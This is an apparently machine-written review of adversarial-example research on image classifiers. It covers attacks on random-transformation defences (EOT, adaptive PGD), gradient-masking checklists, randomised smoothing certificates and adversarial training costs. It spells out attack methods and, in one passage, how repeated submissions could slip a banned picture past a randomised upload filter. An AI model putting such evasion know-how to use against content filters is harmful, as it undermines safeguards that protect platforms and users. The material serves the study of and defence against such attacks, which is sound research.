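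Xie and colleagues had called an attack on all 12,528 patterns "computationally impossible". The table compares the computation needed for a 100-step attack that includes every pattern at each step with that needed for one that samples them. The times assume 500 gradients per second, an illustrative figure. Athalye and colleagues do not say how many draws they used against this defence, but they found 10 per step enough against another randomised defence.

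| Patterns used at each step | Gradients per image | Time for 1,000 images |
|---|---|---|
| The 21 fixed patterns | 2,100 | 70 minutes |
| All 12,528 patterns | 1,252,800 | 29 days |
| 10 random draws | 1,000 | 33 minutes |

Enumerating every pattern would take a lot of computation, though it would be possible for a laboratory with many machines. An attacker doesn't need to, because sampling patterns is enough, and a step with 10 samples takes less computation than a step against the 21 fixed patterns.

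A small sample of patterns is enough to estimate the average gradient because the error depends on the number of draws and how much the gradient varies, not on how many patterns exist. Suppose the gradient for one pixel value is normally distributed across patterns, with a standard deviation three times its mean. One draw gives the right sign 63% of the time, and the average of 10 draws does so 85% of the time. Over 100 steps, the value would then move the right way about 85 times and the wrong way about 15. With steps of 1/255, a net movement of eight steps reaches a perturbation limit of 8/255.

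Xie and colleagues also doubted that the attack would converge, because it would have to make every pattern fail at once. But the defence draws only one pattern per image, so a perturbation that works on most patterns will usually succeed.

Athalye and colleagues reject defences that rely on the attacker running out of computing time. If an attack takes ten seconds on one network and one second on another, but succeeds equally often on both, the first network is no more robust than the second.

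### The same result in image segmentation

*On the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models to Adversarial Attacks* (Arnab, Miksik and Torr, 2017) studies networks that assign a class to each pixel rather than to the whole image. One of these, Deeplab v2, processes the image at 50%, 75% and 100% of its size and combines the results. Arnab et al. attacked each scale separately and then all three together, using the iterative least-likely-class attack at 8/255. The table gives the network's score under attack as a percentage of its clean score. The score measures the overlap between the predicted and true regions.

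| Scale attacked | Tested at 50% | Tested at 75% | Tested at 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 18.0% | 99.5% | 100.0% |
| 75% | 92.0% | 17.9% | 79.0% |
| 100% | 96.9% | 89.9% | 15.5% |
| All three | 20.0% | 20.4% | 16.8% |

Arnab and colleagues found that a perturbation made for one of three scales did little damage at the other two, much as Xie and colleagues had found when they resized attacked images. But a perturbation made for all three scales did almost as much damage at each scale as one made for that scale alone. Arnab and colleagues concluded that attacks computed at several scales could defeat random resizing.

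They also tested four random transformations of the input: JPEG compression at a random quality, blurring, colour changes and conversion to greyscale. All four raised the score considerably when the attack did not account for them. When the attack averaged its gradient over 10 draws, compression and blurring helped only slightly, and colour changes and greyscale conversion did not help.

Arnab and colleagues provide independent support for the method, from a different task and mostly different transformations. They did not test random resizing and padding itself, so their work does not replicate the ImageNet experiment.

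### The version with adversarial training

The competition entry put the random layers in front of an ensemble-trained network, but Athalye and colleagues report a result only for the ordinary Inception v3. In their conference slides, they say they had "not usually" tried the defences together with adversarial training.

The combination of ensemble training and random layers would probably still fail. Ensemble training gives almost no protection against white-box iterative attacks, so nearly all the robustness to them had to come from the random layers, and those gave Inception v3 no robustness against EOT. Averaging predictions over 30 random draws, as the competition entry did, probably would not help much either, because it brings the defence's output closer to the average that EOT attacks.

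Other combinations in the same study did badly. Thermometer encoding turns each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros, and its inventors reported 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10 when they combined it with adversarial training. Athalye and colleagues reduced this to 30%, below the 47% they measured for multi-step adversarial training alone. Adding adversarial training to PixelDefend, which cleans the image before classification, gave no more robustness than adversarial training alone. These results are no substitute for testing random layers combined with adversarial training, which may do slightly better than zero.

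Athalye and colleagues say that they showed their results to the inventors of the defences they attacked. In their paper they thank Cihang Xie for discussion and record no objection from him, but they do record comments from two other groups. One said that its defence might be stronger against an attacker without full knowledge of it, and the other said that its method was never meant as a defence.

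### Five signs of hidden gradients

Athalye and colleagues list five signs that an attack has failed because of gradient masking rather than because the network is robust. The table compares each sign with the results Xie and colleagues had published.

| Sign | Why it is suspicious | In the original results |
|---|---|---|
| Single-step attacks do better than iterative ones | An iterative attack searches more thoroughly, so it has probably got stuck | Clear for two networks, mixed for the other two |
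| Black-box attacks do better than white-box ones | A white-box attacker can also use any black-box attack | No suitable comparison |
| Attacks without a size limit do not always succeed | With no limit, an attacker could replace the whole picture | Present |
| Random search finds adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss | Useful gradients should guide the search better than chance | No random search |
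| A larger budget does not increase success | The larger budget includes every change allowed by the smaller one | Present under FGSM, even without the random layers |

The next table gives the accuracies behind the first sign. All five attacks used 21 patterns, and the defence drew fresh ones.

| Network with random layers | FGSM, 2/255 | FGSM, 5/255 | FGSM, 10/255 | DeepFool | Carlini–Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
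| Inception v3 | 41.2% | 34.0% | 32.8% | 81.3% | 62.9% |
| ResNet-v2-101 | 44.9% | 29.7% | 21.7% | 80.5% | 74.3% |
| Inception-ResNet v2 | 74.3% | 67.3% | 64.5% | 69.4% | 68.3% |
| Inception-ResNet v2, ensemble-trained | 88.9% | 87.5% | 87.9% | 93.5% | 86.1% |

On Inception v3 and ResNet-v2-101, FGSM did far more damage than either iterative attack, even at its smallest budget. On Inception-ResNet v2, it did more damage than both only at its two larger budgets. On the ensemble-trained version, Carlini–Wagner did slightly more damage than FGSM did at any budget, although a difference of one or two points on 500 images means little.

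The comparison is weaker evidence of gradient masking than it appears, because this sign of masking assumes that both attacks have the same budget. Even at 2/255, FGSM makes much larger changes than DeepFool or Carlini–Wagner usually needs. Those two attacks produce fragile images by design, so FGSM images could be expected to fool the classifier after resizing more often, even without masking.

The third sign has the same weakness. Accuracy stayed between 62.9% and 93.5% under DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner, even though neither attack limits the size of the perturbation. But both had nearly always succeeded on the patterns they were attacking, so they did not enlarge the perturbation further. A proper test would have kept enlarging it until it also worked on new patterns.

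The fifth sign reflects FGSM and the underlying networks more than the random layers. Without the layers, the ensemble-trained network's accuracy under FGSM rose from 84.4% at 2/255 to 87.4% at 5/255 and 90.2% at 10/255, which fits the masking that single-step training can produce. But the accuracy of undefended Inception v3 also barely changed (33.2%, 31.1% and 33.0%), because a single large step can overshoot. The sign is more informative for an iterative attack with a fixed budget, which Xie and colleagues did not run.

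The original results therefore justified trying a stronger attack, but were not enough to show that the defence was masking its gradients. The EOT result settled that question for Inception v3.

### Why passing the check proves little

Athalye and colleagues warned that their five signs might not cover every case of masking. Even so, some researchers began to treat the absence of all five as proof that a defence was sound. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) gave parametric noise injection as a counterexample. This defence adds random noise inside an adversarially trained network and learns how strong the noise should be. Its inventors had reported none of the five signs.

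The table gives accuracy on ImageNet at 4/255, with one noise strength per layer. The ResNet-50 classified images into only 100 classes, so its figures are not comparable with those for DeiT-S, a small vision transformer that used all 1,000. Each PGD attack used 10 steps and five restarts.

| Network | PGD, no noise | PGD, with noise | PGD with EOT, with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, 100 classes | 50.9% | 60.6% | 44.5% (25 draws) |
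| DeiT-S, 1,000 classes | 27.2% | 31.1% | 25.9% (5 draws) |

Under ordinary PGD, noise seemed to raise the ResNet-50's accuracy by almost 10 points. When the attack averaged over the noise, a method called expectation over transformation (EOT), accuracy was more than 6 points lower than without noise. Popovic and colleagues tested 16 combinations of network, budget and type of noise, and in all of them accuracy under PGD with EOT was below the noise-free baseline.

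A randomised defence can pass the check because noise may weaken all gradient attacks without changing which are strongest. Iterative attacks can still beat single-step ones, and larger budgets can still do more damage, even though every measured accuracy is too high. The signs are useful as warnings, but their absence is weak evidence that the attack was strong.

The noisy networks may have ended up below the baseline because the noise weakened the attacks used in their fast adversarial training, as it can weaken attacks at test time. The ResNet-50's clean accuracy rose from 78.1% to 82.0% with noise, as one might expect from weaker adversarial training, but Popovic and colleagues did not test this explanation.

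They recommend adding an EOT attack to the check, and concede that even this may miss some cases.

### Nine defences and one correction

Random resizing and padding was one of nine defences that Athalye and colleagues examined. The papers proposing them, all accepted at the machine learning conference ICLR 2018, claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical proof. Ensemble adversarial training, from the same conference, was not included because its paper claimed only black-box security.

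Seven of the nine defences relied on what Athalye and colleagues call obfuscated gradients, meaning gradient masking that results from the defence's design. Causes include randomness, steps with no usable derivative, and very long chains of computation. The table gives each defence's accuracy without additional adversarial training. Budgets are on the 0-to-1 scale.

| Defence | What it does | Dataset and budget | Accuracy under attack |
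|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | Rewrites pixel values as ones and zeros | CIFAR-10, 0.031 | 0% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | Detects attacked images by their distances to other images | CIFAR-10, 0.031 | 5% |
| Input transformations | Crops, compresses or rebuilds the image | ImageNet, ℓ2 budget | 0% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | Switches off random units in the network | CIFAR-10, 0.031 | 0% |
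| Random resizing and padding | Changes the image's size and position | ImageNet, 0.031 | 0% |
| PixelDefend | Moves the image towards more probable ones | CIFAR-10, 0.031 | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | Replaces the image with one from a generative network | MNIST, ℓ2 budget | 55% |
| Multi-step adversarial training | Trains on PGD images | CIFAR-10, 0.031 | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training | Also trains on images made with an earlier network | CIFAR-10, 0.015 | 15% |

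Athalye and colleagues broke six of the seven defences completely and the seventh, Defense-GAN, partly. They could not reduce accuracy under the last two defences below the claimed level. Both train on attacked images and do not try to disrupt the attack.

Dhillon and Carlini (2020) later corrected one of the nine results. *Erratum Concerning the Obfuscated Gradients Attack on Stochastic Activation Pruning* reports that the 2018 study implemented stochastic activation pruning wrongly. The original defence averages its output over many random passes through the network. The 2018 version used a single pass and, to hold clean accuracy at about 83%, drew twice as many units to keep, which weakened the defence.

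The 2018 attack mostly failed against the correct version, reaching its target class on fewer than half of the CIFAR-10 images even after more than 10,000 steps. Dhillon and Carlini then found a sign of gradient masking, because examples made on the undefended network succeeded against the defended one 70% of the time. They changed the attack so that it ran the defended network but took its gradients from the undefended one, and accuracy fell to 0.1%.

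The conclusion about the defence still held, but averaging over random draws had not been enough to establish it. One possible reason is that EOT assumes fixed probabilities. This assumption holds for random resizing and padding, where the chance of drawing a given pattern does not depend on the image. In stochastic activation pruning, however, the chance of keeping a unit depends on how strongly the image activates it, so averaging the gradients of individual draws leaves out part of the true gradient. Dhillon and Carlini do not say whether this caused the failure.

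They add that nobody would have found the error unless both groups had released their code. Xie and colleagues also released theirs, so others can check the attack on random resizing and padding. RobustML publicly lists open-source defences alongside independent analyses of them.

### Adaptive attacks after 2018

The EOT attack on random resizing and padding was adaptive. It used the range of sizes and positions that Xie and colleagues had published, and did not require knowing which pattern would be drawn at test time. Athalye and colleagues argue that every proposed defence should be tested with an adaptive attack, and with a new one whenever the defence changes.

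In slides on evaluation, Athalye and colleagues note that testing a defence on a held-out set of attacks does not count as adaptive. They recommend running gradient descent for more than 100 steps, and perhaps more than 1,000, trying attacks that need no gradient, and plotting accuracy against the attack budget. Evaluators should try to prove the defence wrong and trust it only if a serious attempt fails.

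Within two years, most researchers were testing defences with adaptive attacks, but often not thoroughly enough. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, estimate that the share of defences tested this way rose from almost none in 2017 to one third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They picked 13 defences from leading conferences, almost all of which the inventors had already tested with an adaptive attack. For all 13, they found attacks that reduced accuracy substantially below the claimed level, in most cases to that of an undefended baseline.

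The evaluations failed even though EOT and the other methods they needed were already well known. A common mistake was to reuse an attack that had broken an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one. Some evaluations also maximised a loss that did not track the attack's success, so even a perfect optimiser could have ended with an image the network classified correctly.

Tramèr and colleagues began each evaluation by reading the defence's paper and code for possible weaknesses. They then chose a loss and a way to optimise it, and revised both after each failed attempt. Their final attacks were all simpler than the ones the defences had originally faced. No single strategy would have broken all 13 defences, and they conclude that nobody can fully automate adaptive attacks. Surviving a fixed set of attacks is therefore limited evidence that a defence is robust.

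The survey found the same problem with combined defences as the 2018 study. Many papers claimed that combining their method with adversarial training gave more robustness than either alone, but many of these combinations were less robust than adversarial training by itself. If the attack used in training cannot reliably find adversarial examples through the added defence, the network never learns to resist them.

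Tramèr and colleagues chose the 13 defences to illustrate different ideas, so the sample is not random, but they chose them before knowing which attacks would work. They do not claim that the underlying techniques are worthless. When they contacted the inventors of every defence, one group did not answer and the rest acknowledged that the attacks worked.

Researchers have continued to propose defences based on random transformations. *Gradient Masking All-at-Once* (2024) examines one that changes the image randomly at several resolutions and combines the results from different layers of the network. The defence's inventors claimed 72% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100. The paper treats these figures with suspicion because, in its words, such empirical defences "all end up broken without exception", apart from those based on adversarial training.

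## What test-time randomness can and cannot add

Athalye and colleagues broke random resizing and padding by averaging over its random draws (EOT), which left open whether more randomness, or a different kind, would work better. Later studies suggest that, in general, randomness hinders an attacker much only if it changes the classifier's answers, which also lowers accuracy on clean images. Randomised smoothing, which takes a vote over the classifier's answers to many noisy copies of an image, gives provable robustness, but only to changes far smaller overall than those FGSM usually makes.

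### Breaking the defence without averaging

Gao, Shumailov and colleagues (2022), in *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses*, repeated the attack on random resizing and padding without averaging over random draws. The 2018 attack took 1,000 steps with 30 draws at each, or 30,000 gradients per image. Gao and colleagues used 200 steps with one new draw at each, and the attack still succeeded on every image at 8/255. They describe their attack as untargeted, which is easier than reaching the random target classes reported in 2018.

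A single draw per step is enough because an iterative attack averages over its steps. Moves that work against most draws add up, and the rest tend to cancel. In the earlier example, one draw gave the right sign for a pixel value 63% of the time. At that rate, 200 steps give 126 moves in the right direction and 74 in the wrong one. The net 52 moves of 1/255 are more than enough to reach the limit of 8/255.

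Other transformations did no better. Gao and colleagues rotated ImageNet images by a random angle of up to 90 degrees either way and allowed the attacker 50 gradients per image. At 8/255, untargeted attacks succeeded on 100% of images and targeted attacks on 99.0%, whether the attacker used 50 steps with one random rotation per step or 10 steps with five per step.

The 2018 result therefore made these defences look harder to break than they were. Gao and colleagues recommend tuning a standard attack first and turning to EOT only if that fails.

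### Accuracy and protection pull against each other

A classifier F is invariant to a set of transformations if F(t(x)) = F(x) for every image x and every transformation t in the set. If this held exactly, the defended and undefended classifiers would give the same answers, so any image that fooled one would fool the other.

Random resizing and padding lowered the accuracy of Xie and colleagues' four networks on clean images by less than three points, without any retraining. This is convenient for users, but it also means that the size and position of those images hardly affected the networks' answers.

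However, high clean accuracy shows invariance only on clean images. A defence could in principle make predictions stable on clean images and erratic on attacked ones, which is roughly what happened with DeepFool. Gao and colleagues suggest this as a goal for future defences. But the attacker chooses the attacked image, and an attack that uses its whole budget can search for one that the classifier consistently gets wrong.

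A defender can instead widen the range of transformations until they seriously disrupt the attack. This also lowers accuracy on clean images, so the defender retrains the network on transformed images to recover it. Gao and colleagues argue that the retraining removes most of the protection.

### A model small enough to solve exactly

The proof of the trade-off uses a setting where each input is a single number x. Inputs from the two classes follow bell curves centred on −1 and +1, each with a standard deviation of 1. The best classifier puts its boundary at zero and is right 84.1% of the time. The attacker may move x by up to 1.

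The defence adds a random number with mean 1 and standard deviation 1. This centres the two classes on 0 and 2, so without retraining the boundary is in the wrong place. Retraining moves the boundary to 1, and a vote over many draws then cancels the remaining noise. *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses* gives the clean and robust accuracies in its appendix, and the last column is their product.

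| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Still right under attack, of those right before | Right before and under attack, of all inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 84.1% | 59.4% | 50% |
| Random shift, no retraining | 71.1% | 70.4% | 50% |
| Random shift, retrained | 76.0% | 65.8% | 50% |
| Random shift, retrained, many votes | 84.1% | 59.4% | 50% |

The random shift does not change robust accuracy as a share of all inputs. Gao and colleagues measure an 11-point gain because they count only inputs that the classifier gets right before the attack, and the shift reduces the number of those inputs.

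This equality holds only when the attacker's limit is 1. At a limit of 0.5, the undefended classifier stays correct under attack on 69.1% of all inputs, and the retrained randomised classifier on 63.8%. At a limit of 1.5, the figures are 30.9% for the undefended classifier and 36.2% for the randomised one. The noise moves the result towards 50%, so it helps only where the attack would otherwise succeed on most inputs.

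The theorem shows that as retraining moves the boundary from 0 to 1, the random classifier agrees strictly more often with the undefended one, and its robust accuracy, as Gao and colleagues define it, strictly falls. Voting then makes the two classifiers always agree and returns robust accuracy to its undefended value. The proof covers only this model, with one kind of random shift, so evidence about image classifiers must come from experiments.

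### The trade-off in image classifiers

Gao and colleagues ran their retraining experiments on ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, to save computation. They applied up to six random transformations, including blurring, swirling and reducing the number of colour levels. Retraining on transformed images brought clean accuracy back above 90%, but the attack's success rate also rose to nearly 100%.

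The same pattern appeared with random noise. When the noise had a standard deviation of 0.3 or more on the 0-to-1 pixel scale, a targeted attack on the original network almost never succeeded. The attack succeeded much more often after the network was retrained on noisy images.

These attacks used 200 steps without EOT. Random variation in a network's output makes the attacker's gradients less reliable, so part of the apparent robustness before retraining may have come from a weak attack. The experiments show that retraining makes the same attack more effective, but they don't measure how robust the original network would have been against a stronger attack.

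On full ImageNet, Gao and colleagues tested how much randomness is needed for EOT to help. Against random noise injection with low variation, attacks using 100 steps with one draw per step and 10 steps with ten draws per step both succeeded almost every time. They then attacked a network that its developers had trained with noise of standard deviation 0.5. With 1,000 gradients per image, a targeted attack succeeded on 34.8% of images using one draw per step and on 40.3% using ten. Strong randomness makes attacks harder, but this network classified only 57% of clean images correctly.

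### Repeated attempts and votes

A classifier that draws fresh random numbers for each query also gives an attacker repeated chances. Suppose an attacked image fools it in 10% of draws. One attempt will probably fail, but the probability of at least one success in 20 attempts is

$$1-0.9^{20}\approx 0.88$$

If an attacker can submit the same image repeatedly and needs only one success, for example to get a banned picture past an upload filter, the perturbation does not have to work on most random draws.

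The attacker may not need a perturbation. The defended Inception v3 of Xie and colleagues misclassified 2.7% of its clean test images. If every image had a 2.7% chance of error on each random draw, the network would misclassify 42% of them at least once in 20 draws. The true share is lower, because errors are likely to concentrate on difficult images.

Voting over many draws largely removes this weakness. If each draw has a 10% chance of error, the chance that 11 or more of 21 draws are wrong is about one in 700,000. But voting also makes a successful attack more reliable. If an image fools the classifier in 60% of draws, always with the same wrong class, a vote over 101 draws will be wrong about 98% of the time.

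The vote therefore removes most of the unpredictability that was supposed to stop the attacker. *Stochastic Security* (2020), which proposes its own randomised defence, points out that the average output over all draws is a deterministic function of the image. It recommends attacking this average, with enough draws to estimate it accurately, and notes that evaluations typically used only 10 to 30.

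Gao and colleagues think random transformations can still help against attackers who know little about the transformations and can make few queries, because the randomness adds noise to the attackers' search. Even then, an attacker may be able to work out the transformations and average over them on a private copy of the model. Tramèr and colleagues similarly concluded from their 2020 study of adaptive attacks that randomness rarely helps a defence unless there is a principled reason for including it.

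### The Barrage of Random Transforms

In 2019, Raff and colleagues proposed the most ambitious defence of this kind, the Barrage of Random Transforms. It chooses several transformations from a pool of about 25, gives each a random strength and applies them in random order. According to *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses* (Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner, 2022), Raff and colleagues claimed 24 times the robust accuracy of adversarial training.

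Accuracy cannot exceed 100%, so a 24-fold gain is possible only if the adversarially trained network's accuracy under attack was at most about 4%. The single-step-trained network of Kurakin and colleagues, for example, had 1.5% accuracy under an iterative attack at 16/255, and 24 times that is 36%. The ratio alone therefore does not show that the Barrage defence beat good multi-step adversarial training.

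Some of its transformations, such as JPEG compression, have no useful derivative. Raff and colleagues trained small neural networks to imitate the transformations and took gradients through these networks instead. Sitawarin and colleagues tested this attack on their own version of the defence, because the original code and weights were not public. They used Imagenette, the same ten-class subset as Gao and colleagues, with perturbations of up to 16/255. The table gives accuracy under 40-step PGD with EOT.

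| Transformations | No attack | Gradients through imitating networks | Treating each transformation as if it did nothing | Exact gradients wherever available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly the full set | 88.1% | 52.3% | 36.5% | 25.2% |
| Only those with exact gradients | 87.4% | 65.3% | 41.3% | 26.1% |

The original attack was less effective than one that ignored the transformations when computing gradients. One reason is that each network imitating a transformation computed an output pixel from inputs at most 11 pixels away, whereas a random crop can move a pixel much further across a 224-pixel image. The original evaluation therefore probably overstated the defence's robustness.

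Sitawarin and colleagues then tried to build the best defence of this type, using 33 transformations with exact gradients and an automated search for the most robust settings. Ordinary EOT was not enough against this version.

| Attack | Imagenette, 16/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89.0% | 81.1% |
| AutoAttack with EOT | 85.5% | 61.1% |
| PGD with EOT | 70.8% | 33.8% |
| Attack of Sitawarin and colleagues | 6.3% | 29.9% |

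The new attack averages the class scores over separate draws, whereas EOT averages the gradients, and then increases the gap between the highest-scoring wrong class and the true one. It also gives more weight to gradients that pass through skip connections, as the transfer attack by Wu and colleagues does, and combines several momentum terms that carry information over from earlier steps. Accuracy on Imagenette fell only to 23% with the new momentum method alone, and to 51% with the other two changes but no momentum.

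The changes to the loss and the skip connections make the gradient vary less between draws, and momentum smooths out much of the remaining noise. Even so, the attack needed more than 1,000 steps before accuracy stopped falling. So the transformations made adversarial examples harder to find but did not remove them.

AutoAttack did badly because it usually stops attacking an image after one misclassification, which a random classifier can make by chance. Sitawarin and colleagues measured the 85.5% accuracy on fresh random draws. Accuracy was 77.3% if they counted an image as lost after any error during the attack, because the attacker then benefits from repeated attempts.

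On Imagenette, two forms of multi-step adversarial training kept 37.1% and 33.2% accuracy under attack, compared with 6.3% for the tuned random defence. Adding adversarial training to the random defence raised its accuracy only to 8.7%. On CIFAR-10, the combination reached 41.3%, still below the 45.3% and 46.9% for adversarial training without random transformations. Sitawarin and colleagues think the 50-step attack they used in training was too weak for the network to learn much from it.

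They tested on ten classes rather than full ImageNet, so they did not measure the original claim directly. But ten classes should be easier to defend than 1,000, so the defence is unlikely to do better on the full dataset.

Two other random defences, stochastic activation pruning and a multi-resolution ensemble, have results only on the small images of the CIFAR datasets. Gao and colleagues broke stochastic activation pruning on CIFAR-10 with one random draw per attack step, but they used the 2018 evaluation code and may have inherited the error that Dhillon and Carlini had corrected. *Gradient Masking All-at-Once* disputes the claims made for the multi-resolution ensemble.

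### Randomised smoothing

Gaussian noise can do something that random resizing cannot. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, start from any classifier f and define a smoothed classifier g, which returns the class that f gives most often for noisy copies of the image:

$$g(x)=\arg\max_{c}\;P\big[f(x+z)=c\big],\qquad z\sim\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I)$$

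Here z adds an independent random value with standard deviation σ to every pixel value. Let p_A be the probability of the most common class and p_B that of the runner-up. Cohen and colleagues prove that g gives the same answer for every image within an ℓ2 distance of

$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big)$$

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. In practice, they replace p_B with 1 − p_A, which simplifies the radius to σΦ⁻¹(p_A). If σ is 0.5 and f gives the same class for 90% of noisy copies, the radius is 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64.

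The proof asks how badly an attack of a given length could hurt the vote. Adding a perturbation δ to the image moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by δ. The most vulnerable classifier has a flat decision boundary at right angles to this movement, and the winning class's share falls to

$$\Phi\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\Big)$$

In the example, a perturbation of length 0.5 could reduce the share from 90% to 61%, which is still a majority, but one of length 0.7 could reduce it to 45%. Cohen and colleagues also prove that no larger radius can be guaranteed from the class probabilities alone.

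Randomised smoothing's guarantee works because the noise is much larger than the perturbation. Many noisy copies of the attacked image could just as easily have come from the original, so the classifier's votes on the two images cannot differ much. Random resizing creates no such overlap, since every resized copy of an attacked image still contains the resized perturbation. Smoothing also does not depend on hiding the noise from the attacker, because its guarantee applies to the vote over all possible draws of the noise.

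The underlying network must still classify noisy images well. Cohen and colleagues trained a separate ResNet-50 on noisy images for each noise level. An ordinary ResNet-50 classifies about 76% of clean images correctly, while the smoothed versions classified 44–67% correctly.

### Computing a certificate

Nobody can calculate p_A exactly for a large network, so the procedure estimates it by sampling. It classifies 100 noisy copies to guess the winning class and then another 100,000 to find a lower bound for p_A. If the bound is above one half, the procedure returns the class and a radius. Otherwise it abstains. Cohen and colleagues capped the chance of an invalid certificate at 0.1% per image.

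Certified accuracy at a given radius is the share of images classified correctly with a certified radius at least that large. The table gives the results of Cohen and colleagues on 500 ImageNet images, with the best noise level for each radius. Lengths use the 0-to-1 pixel scale and are not divided by the number of values. With 500 images, sampling error is about four percentage points either way for the larger percentages.

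| ℓ2 radius | Certified accuracy | Clean accuracy | Noise level σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% | 0.25 |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% | 0.5 |
| 2.0 | 19% | 57% | 0.5 |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% | 1.0 |

Certifying one image took 110 seconds. Consistent with this, *RRISE* (2026) reports over 1,500 GPU-hours for all 50,000 validation images. Classifying an image without certifying it took 0.15 seconds, using 100 noisy copies and σ = 0.25. Accuracy was 65%, though the classifier abstained on 12% of images.

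The number of samples also limits the certified radius. Even if all 100,000 noisy copies receive the same class, p_A could be slightly below 1, so the largest radius that can be certified is about 3.8σ, or 0.95 at σ = 0.25. Certifying a larger radius requires more noise or far more samples.

### Certified accuracy since 2019

No single noise level works well for all images, because low noise cannot certify large radii and high noise reduces accuracy at small ones. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) chooses the level separately for each image. An attacker might alter the image to change the level chosen, so the method uses a second smoothed classifier to choose the level and certifies that the choice will not change within some radius. The final certified radius is the smaller of the two classifiers' radii.

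On ImageNet, Sun and colleagues report gains over earlier methods of 8.6% at radius 0.5, 17.1% at 1.0 and 9.1% at 1.5. They describe their CIFAR-10 gains as relative, so the ImageNet gains probably are too. A relative gain of 17.1% would raise a certified accuracy of 40%, for example, to about 47%. The method added about 60% to the computation per prediction.

Sun and colleagues use a diffusion model to remove noise before classification. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025) do the same in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, and claim the best certified ℓ2 results on ImageNet at the time.

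Other recent work aims to reduce the sampling. *RRISE* trains a network to predict the smoothed class probabilities directly and uses held-out examples to set a safety margin for the certified radii. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) calculates how noise passes through a linear approximation of the network. It reports higher certified accuracy than standard smoothing on ImageNet and CIFAR-10, and nearly ten times faster certification. A certificate based on a linear approximation presumably depends on the approximation's accuracy, whereas Cohen and colleagues' guarantee assumes nothing about the network.

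ImageNet classifiers can also be certified without random noise. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) builds networks whose output never changes by more than their input does, in ℓ2 distance. If the top class leads by a margin m, no perturbation shorter than m/√2 can change the answer, so one pass through the network is enough for an exact certificate. The largest ImageNet models in the paper have one to two billion parameters and improve certified accuracy at a radius of 1 by up to 8% over earlier networks of this kind.

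### Why the guarantee says little about FGSM

FGSM changes every pixel value, and even small changes add up to a large ℓ2 length. The ResNet-50 of Cohen and colleagues takes images of 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values each, or 150,528 values in all. If each changes by ε, the ℓ2 length is

$$\|\delta\|_2=\epsilon\sqrt{150{,}528}\approx 388\,\epsilon$$

Changing every value in a 224×224 colour image by 8/255 produces a perturbation with an L2 length of 12.2. That is more than 24 times 0.5, the radius at which Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of images. A perturbation of length 0.5, spread evenly over the image, changes each value by about a third of 1/255.

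Even the smallest budget in the early ImageNet tests is difficult to certify. At 2/255, the perturbation's length is 3.04, just over the radius at which certified accuracy was 12%. At 4/255, the length is 6.1. No classifier in the table could certify that radius for any image, because with 100,000 samples the largest certifiable radius is 3.8, even at σ = 1. Certifying 8/255 with that many samples would require noise with a standard deviation of about 3.2, more than three times the range from black to white.

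A smoothed classifier need not fail at these budgets. Gao and colleagues attacked the σ = 0.5 network at 8/255, using 1,000 gradients per image and ten draws per step to push each image towards one fixed class. The attack succeeded on 40.3% of images, although the perturbations could be far longer than any certified radius. An untargeted attack, or one with more steps and draws, would probably have succeeded more often. The certificate gives no information beyond its radius, so the only way to estimate a smoothed classifier's robustness to FGSM-sized changes is to attack it.

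## Training on multi-step examples and the robustness it reaches on ImageNet

In 2018, Athalye and colleagues could not reduce the accuracy of two of the nine defences they tested below the claimed level. Both trained the network on attacked images. The stronger one, multi-step adversarial training, was too slow at the time for most groups to try on ImageNet, but it has since become practical. The best networks on the main public leaderboard classify about 60% of images correctly at an attack budget of 4/255, while an undefended ResNet-50 classifies none correctly at the same budget.

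### Why training needs a strong attack

Single-step and multi-step training both use the min–max objective given earlier, which is to find weights that keep the loss low on the worst image within the budget. Madry and colleagues made this objective standard and used PGD for the inner maximum. According to *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* (2022), most later work on defences builds on their method.

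At every update, the training program runs PGD against the current weights and then takes an ordinary training step on the attacked images. A result from optimisation, Danskin's theorem, justifies that training step. If the loss is smooth and δ* is the single worst change for the current weights, then

$$\nabla_\theta \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon} J(x+\delta,\,y;\,\theta)=\nabla_\theta J(x+\delta^{*},\,y;\,\theta)$$

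The program can therefore treat the worst image as fixed while it updates the weights, without calculating how the update would change that image.

But this is only true at the maximum. Suppose one allowed change to an image gives a loss of 3 and another gives a loss of 1. Training on the first change reduces the worst-case loss of 3. If the attack finds the second change instead, training reduces the smaller loss, and the larger one may stay at 3 or grow. FGSM training can fail this way once the loss surface becomes curved. PGD does not guarantee the maximum either, but it usually comes closer.

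### The computation on ImageNet

Each PGD step requires a forward and a backward pass through the network to compute the loss gradient with respect to the image, and the weight update requires one more of each. Training with k attack steps therefore takes k + 1 gradient computations per image, compared with one in ordinary training.

Training on ImageNet's 1.28 million images for 90 epochs (passes over the data), a common schedule, takes 115 million gradient computations without an attack and 1.27 billion with a 10-step attack. The times below assume an illustrative speed of 1,000 gradients per second.

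| Training | Epochs | Attack steps | Gradient computations | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90 | 0 | 115 million | 32 hours |
| FGSM | 90 | 1 | 231 million | 64 hours |
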